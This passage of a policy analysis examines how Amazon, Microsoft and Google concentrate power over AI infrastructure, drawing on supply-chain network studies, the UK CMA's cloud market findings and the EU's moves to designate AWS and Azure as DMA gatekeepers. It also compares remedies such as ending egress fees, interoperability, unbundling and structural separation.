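The AI-term counts have a similar weakness. Van der Vlist and colleagues describe "AI" as a powerful marketing term, so a company has a reason to add it to a page even when the product has barely changed. Using the companies' own idea of AI avoids an arbitrary definition, but it also carries their exaggerations into the counts.

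Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, is more cautious about such documents, calling them strategic and self-serving. Luitse warns that they probably obscure the risks of the products they promote, and that the means of control are likely to be in contracts and terms of service. The FTC later found one example, a parity clause in a partnership contract.

The product data are also old. "Big AI" acknowledges that they were collected before the three companies released many new AI products in spring 2023. The map therefore leaves out Bedrock, which Amazon announced that April. A repeat of the study would almost certainly find AI terms on many more pages, especially Amazon's, but it would be hard to tell how much of the increase came from new technology and how much from new advertising.

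### The same clouds from 2017 to 2021

Luitse used a similar method to trace how the same three clouds developed their AI products between January 2017 and April 2021, drawing on archived product pages, company blogs, press releases and industry reports. Much of the integration in the 2023 map was therefore under way well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Luitse argues that vertical integration is one of three ways the cloud companies try to gain power over AI. They link their chips, development tools and finished models. By April 2021, Amazon's SageMaker had 23 components, for tasks ranging from labelling data to monitoring a finished model. Customers could use Amazon's own AI chips only through SageMaker or an Amazon programming kit.

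The companies also adapt general tools to particular industries, which Luitse calls complementary innovation. For instance, Amazon sells factories a system called Monitron, which detects faults in machinery and is based on technology from Amazon's own warehouses.

The remaining source of power is abstraction, or hiding technical detail behind a simple interface. With Azure's Machine Learning Designer, customers could build a model by dragging blocks on a screen instead of writing code. But they could not change the code behind the blocks, and they had to run the model on Azure's Kubernetes Service.

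That requirement is better evidence of lock-in than a line in the citation network, because the tool gave customers no alternative. However, it applied to one product, which Microsoft designed for people with little programming experience. Luitse also sees the clouds' support for open-source frameworks (free toolkits for building models) as a way to draw developers in. But a developer whose framework runs on several clouds can leave more easily, so the same support can reduce lock-in.

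Luitse's history adds historical detail to the 2023 map but does not independently confirm it, because both studies rely largely on what Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish about themselves.

### A map of the wider industry

In November 2026, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues published a much larger map, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, based on different evidence. They started with 36 developers of AI models and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then ran each of more than 13,000 documents through an OpenAI language model twice to record which organisations supplied, funded, owned or worked with each other.

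After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that rarely appeared, the researchers had a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked a random sample of 50 relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct in every respect, one had the wrong status, and they could no longer check the sources for the other four.

Google has the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia (1,163), Microsoft (1,031), OpenAI (981), Anthropic (771) and Amazon (522). All three cloud companies are among the six best-connected organisations, which fits the "Big AI" thesis.

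Cen and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, counting only links between companies. The index is the sum of each company's squared share, here its share of those links. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal-sized companies |
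|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83 |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |

Computing and hardware, where the "Big AI" article expects dependence to be greatest, is the most concentrated part, but its most important connection points are chip and infrastructure companies rather than the clouds. When the researchers used an algorithm to group closely connected organisations, Nvidia had computing links to 165 organisations outside its own group, compared with 46 each for Microsoft and Google and 33 for Amazon. In a separate ranking of who supplies whom, chip companies such as TSMC and Broadcom and smaller infrastructure firms such as Crusoe ranked highest.

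Across the whole network, the algorithm grouped Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, and it put Google in a third group. These groups match the best-known partnerships, but 55% of all links connect different groups. Dealing with several clouds at once, as AI companies did in the 2023 deals, seems to be common across the industry.

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising. The top tenth's share and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, have both trended upwards since the end of 2023. But the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also grown, which normally indicates less concentration. Both can happen if the number of large companies grows while they pull further ahead of many small ones.

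The rankings partly reflect the search's 36 starting points, which included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. Google was included twice, as Google AI and as its laboratory DeepMind, which probably exaggerates its lead. The links represent reported relationships of any size, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration than they found.

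## What dependence means for customers and for competition policy

Van der Vlist and colleagues warn that high switching costs could lock customers into the three clouds, but they do not measure those costs. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the subject for two years, and its *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) contains much better evidence.

### How a customer gets locked in

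A retailer that has run its online shop on AWS for five years might store its sales records there, train its recommendation model in SageMaker and employ engineers who know Amazon's tools. Moving to Google Cloud would cost it money in several ways.

Cloud companies charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds. At a hypothetical fee of 5 cents a gigabyte, a retailer with 500 terabytes of data would pay $25,000 to leave. If the retailer keeps its data with Amazon but analyses it with Google's AI tools, it pays again each time it moves more data to Google. The CMA found that egress fees make up the largest share of cloud spending for smaller customers and those with a lot of stored data. The fees also give cloud companies less reason to compete for each other's customers.

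The retailer would also have to rewrite software and retrain its engineers, because each cloud has its own features and interfaces. If it moved only part of its system, the two parts would communicate more slowly than before. The CMA adds that cloud companies tell customers too little about how to get around these problems.

Many customers have also promised to spend a certain amount with one provider, which encourages them to put new work there. Some depend on the provider's other products too. Microsoft sells Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, which many businesses can't or won't replace. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charges Amazon and Google more for such software than it charges its own cloud customers, and in most cases customers can't take existing licences for certain products to those rivals. A business may therefore choose Azure because of the software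 it already uses.

The CMA did not object to all of these practices. It concluded that spending commitments in their current form do not harm competition, because rivals can profitably compete against them. It reached a similar conclusion about cloud credits, but said they could become harmful if their value grew or their scope changed. The finding on credits weakens the case in "Big AI" against startup programmes, though credits can still tie an individual startup to one cloud.

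### How often customers switch

Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year, according to the CMA. Using several clouds at once is more common, but still unusual among small and medium-sized customers. Large customers do it more often, although they usually spend most of their money with one provider.

The 1% figure measures customers' behaviour, so it doesn't measure the costs of switching. Some customers presumably stay because they are satisfied, and customers told the CMA that the clouds offer quality and innovation. But many also said that the costs of switching or using several clouds outweigh the benefits.

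Profits are probably better evidence of weak competition. For several years, Amazon and Microsoft have earned returns on their clouds well above their cost of capital, the return that investors require. If customers could leave easily, rivals would have a strong incentive to attract them with lower prices. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculates that if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. The 5% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

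These findings are about cloud customers in general. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, and that a small number of model developers were the main renters of specialised AI computing. Its report provides good evidence that businesses rarely leave their cloud providers, but much less evidence on whether AI is the reason.

### Owning both the cloud and the store

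The main policy point in "Big AI" is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have "dual power" over computing infrastructure and marketplaces. Van der Vlist and colleagues relate this to the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets special rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. In the DMA's terms, each of the three companies offers both a "cloud computing service", such as Amazon's SageMaker, and an "online intermediation service", such as AWS Marketplace.

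Suppose a small company sells software that detects fraudulent payments. It rents servers from AWS, sells through AWS Marketplace and competes with Amazon Fraud Detector. Amazon sets the company's computing prices, runs the store where customers find it and decides what to charge for the rival product. The company could move its software to another cloud, but it might lose the customers who shop in Amazon's store.

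Van der Vlist and colleagues give no example of a cloud company using this position against a seller, so the dual power is a reason for concern rather than a documented abuse. They propose no remedy, but they predict that regulators will examine partnerships such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI. The FTC had begun to do so by the time the article came out.

In Utrecht University's *What are platforms?*, an interview about digital platforms of all kinds, Helmond wants systems from different companies to work together and customers to be able to take their data with them, much as people keep a phone number when they change provider. The interview also recommends open-source alternatives, such as the Nextcloud software that Dutch universities are considering in place of Microsoft 365, and independent oversight by researchers, journalists and civil society groups. Most of these proposals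 would make it easier to leave a platform or see how it operates. They would not stop one company from owning both a cloud and its store, although Helmond also says governments can limit platforms' power directly.

### The EU's plan to regulate AWS and Azure

The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, opened three investigations into cloud computing on November 18, 2025. Two are about whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers, and the third is about whether the DMA's existing rules work for clouds, according to the Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025).

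On June 25, 2026, the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, both their clouds should be designated as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Neither cloud meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, which include user numbers, so the Commission relied on other grounds. Its announcement, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), cites their large and settled customer bases, apparent lock-in and high switching costs, and investments that seem to have far outpaced competitors'.

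The Commission had not announced a final decision by December 6, 2026. Bloomberg reported in October that the Commission planned to designate both clouds as gatekeepers in November but that the date could slip (cited in Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). Reuters has since cited two unnamed sources who say the designation is coming (cited in Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*).

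If the Commission goes ahead, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. The DMA would stop them from favouring their own products and require them to work with rival services and let customers move their data. Stan notes that fines can reach 10% of a company's global sales, or 20% for repeat offences.

The European Commission also says that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". This differs sharply from the CMA's conclusion 11 months earlier, but demand for AI grew quickly in those months, and the CMA had expected AI to become more important. The Commission's view is preliminary, and its announcement doesn't include the evidence behind it. If the finding is confirmed, it would support the article's claim that the spread of AI strengthens the largest clouds.

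From January 12, 2027, a separate EU law, the Data Act, will ban charges for switching cloud providers. Stan reports that Amazon argues the EU therefore already regulates clouds, and that extra rules under the DMA could deter investment in Europe.

### The UK's negotiated approach

The CMA's investigators recommended in July 2025 that its board prioritise investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. This is roughly the UK's equivalent of gatekeeper status and would allow the regulator to impose binding rules. In March 2026 the board chose to work with the two companies on voluntary changes instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) describes what they had done or planned to do for UK customers:

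- remove egress fees for customers who are switching at least one service, for a period of at least 180 days
- lower the fees for customers who use several clouds
- sell direct connections between their own data centres and to Google's
- give customers and competitors a clear way to request technical information and features that help clouds work together

The technology news site The Stack reports that AWS gives customers credits to cover the cost of switching and charges them at cost for moving other data to a new provider. Tech Policy Press points out that the commitments are not binding. The CMA kept the option of formal action and said the effect on customers' choices "remains to be seen".

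The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found no material progress on Microsoft's software licences, and in May 2026 it opened a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software. On October 16 it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). It also said Amazon and Microsoft could do more to improve choice in cloud services. In November it began collecting evidence about two technologies that affect how easily applications work across clouds: identity and access management, which controls who can use a system, and Kubernetes, open-source software for running applications across many servers.

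### Why regulators target two companies

"Big AI" covers three companies, but neither regulator has proposed special status for Google's cloud. The main reason seems to be its small market share in Europe. According to the CMA, Amazon and Microsoft each have 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing, storage and networking in the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google has 5% to 10%. Google is also one of the companies that Microsoft's licensing terms put at a disadvantage.

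Selecting companies by their share of the whole cloud market makes sense for ordinary cloud customers, but less so for AI. Google designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic has promised to pay Google a larger minimum amount than it has promised to pay Amazon or Microsoft. The CMA lists Google alongside Amazon and Microsoft as a strong supplier of AI computing and services. A regulator that looks only at overall cloud share could miss one of the most important suppliers to AI developers.

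It is also unclear how much of AI the measures will cover. The DMA has no separate category for AI models. Designation could still cover AI services that customers buy as part of a cloud, such as Amazon's Bedrock, depending on how the Commission defines AWS and Azure in its decision. In the UK, the investigation of Microsoft's business software covers the AI assistants built into it. Amazon and Microsoft are adopting standards for connecting AI agents to their clouds, which the CMA thinks may eventually make switching easier.

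Cloud marketplaces are mostly missing from these plans. The Commission didn't mention AWS Marketplace or Azure Marketplace when it announced its preliminary findings. Amazon is already a gatekeeper for its shopping marketplace, but that is separate from AWS Marketplace. So regulators have moved much further on the infrastructure side of the "dual power" than on the marketplace side.

The measures would also do little for AI developers with large cloud contracts. Free data transfers don't release Anthropic from its minimum payments, and the UK's voluntary steps don't address the parity clause that the FTC found.

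### The case against intervention

The three clouds compete with one another. In a statement published by the trade site TVBEurope, AWS said the CMA had disregarded "clear evidence of robust competition" and that cloud computing had cut costs and given customers more choice. The law firm Steptoe argues that cloud computing has no single monopolist and that the market's parts are closely connected, so forceful intervention in one of them is risky. It therefore considers the UK's negotiated changes sensible.

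Cloud providers do seem to compete for new customers. UK spending on cloud services has grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, which gives every provider a chance to win new business, and Google has been gaining share worldwide. But a company can compete hard for new customers while charging existing ones more than it could if they were free to leave. Competition can also be weak in a market without a single monopolist. The CMA concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each have significant market power.

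Scale is another argument for the large clouds. The CMA found that they have lower average costs than small ones, so breaking them up could make computing more expensive. But lower costs benefit customers only if prices fall too. The CMA found that some prices had risen and others had fallen, while Amazon's and Microsoft's returns stayed high. Scale also makes it harder for new competitors to enter, because they have to spend heavily on data centres before they can match the large clouds' costs.

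Open-weight models may be the best way to avoid lock-in. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware, so a customer that dislikes Amazon's prices can move the same model to Azure, to a specialist such as CoreWeave or to its own servers. Customers can't do this with a model that is available only through one cloud's service.

Van der Vlist and colleagues object that "open" AI still needs computing power for training and everyday use, so calling it open can hide its dependence on infrastructure. They point to Hugging Face's reliance on AWS. They are right that an open-weight model still needs computing power, but it lets customers choose who supplies that power, a choice that lock-in takes away. The article also mentions smaller models, such as Meta's LLaMA, that can run on mobile devices, so for some uses a customer may not need a cloud at all.

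A portable model doesn't make the rest of a product portable. An insurer that uses an open-weight model to assess claims may still keep its records in an Azure database and control access with Microsoft's security tools. To switch clouds, it would have to move or replace both and retest the whole system. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching, at least to some degree.

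### Comparing the remedies

Gatekeeper status would let the Commission enforce rules such as interoperability and the unbundling of services, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. Despite its headline, the article reports only the preliminary finding. Kim and Widder go further and urge structural separation, which would stop one company from owning both a piece of infrastructure and businesses that rely on it.

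| Remedy | What it would make easier | What it would not change | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending transfer fees | Moving data to another cloud | The need to rewrite software and retrain staff | Voluntary steps in the UK; EU ban on switching charges from January 2027 |
| Interoperability | Running an application across several clouds | Licence prices and ownership of the marketplaces | Voluntary steps in the UK; an EU duty if the Commission designates AWS and Azure |
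| Unbundling | Using one company's software on another's cloud | Technical differences between clouds | UK proposal to give Microsoft strategic market status |
| Structural separation | Competing with products that a cloud company now owns | The need for large amounts of computing | No proposal from either regulator |

Ending transfer fees is the simplest of these measures, since a regulator can check a bill more easily than a software interface. It would help customers with a lot of data and fairly standard software. A ban that applies only to switching does less for customers who want to combine two clouds, because they move data regularly without leaving either provider.

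Interoperability would probably help more customers, because it deals with the engineering work that remains once data transfers are free. But it is harder to get right, because common standards work best for features that all clouds share, and customers often choose a cloud for features that others lack. Customers told the CMA that they value such innovation and want any solution to preserve it.

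Unbundling addresses a narrower problem. If Microsoft charged the same for its software on every cloud, customers could choose between clouds on their merits. This would help Amazon and Google compete with Azure, but it might do little for smaller cloud companies and wouldn't reduce customers' dependence on the three clouds as a group.

Structural separation would address the dual power most directly, but much depends on what regulators choose to separate. Separating AI from the rest of the cloud would be difficult if AI is now a component of databases, storage and security tools, as van der Vlist and colleagues argue. A ban on investing in AI customers would be easier to define. Anthropic could probably cope with such a ban now that it has sold shares to the public, but young startups might lose funding and computing power they can't get elsewhere.

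The marketplaces would be easier to split off. Amazon already sells some of its store's software to US customers who have no AWS account, so a store can operate with looser ties to a cloud. A milder option would be to extend to these stores the DMA's ban on gatekeepers favouring their own products. Amazon could then keep both businesses, but it couldn't rank Fraud Detector above a rival's product just because Amazon owns it. Such a rule would be much easier to reverse than a break-up, but regulators would need access to the ranking system to enforce it.
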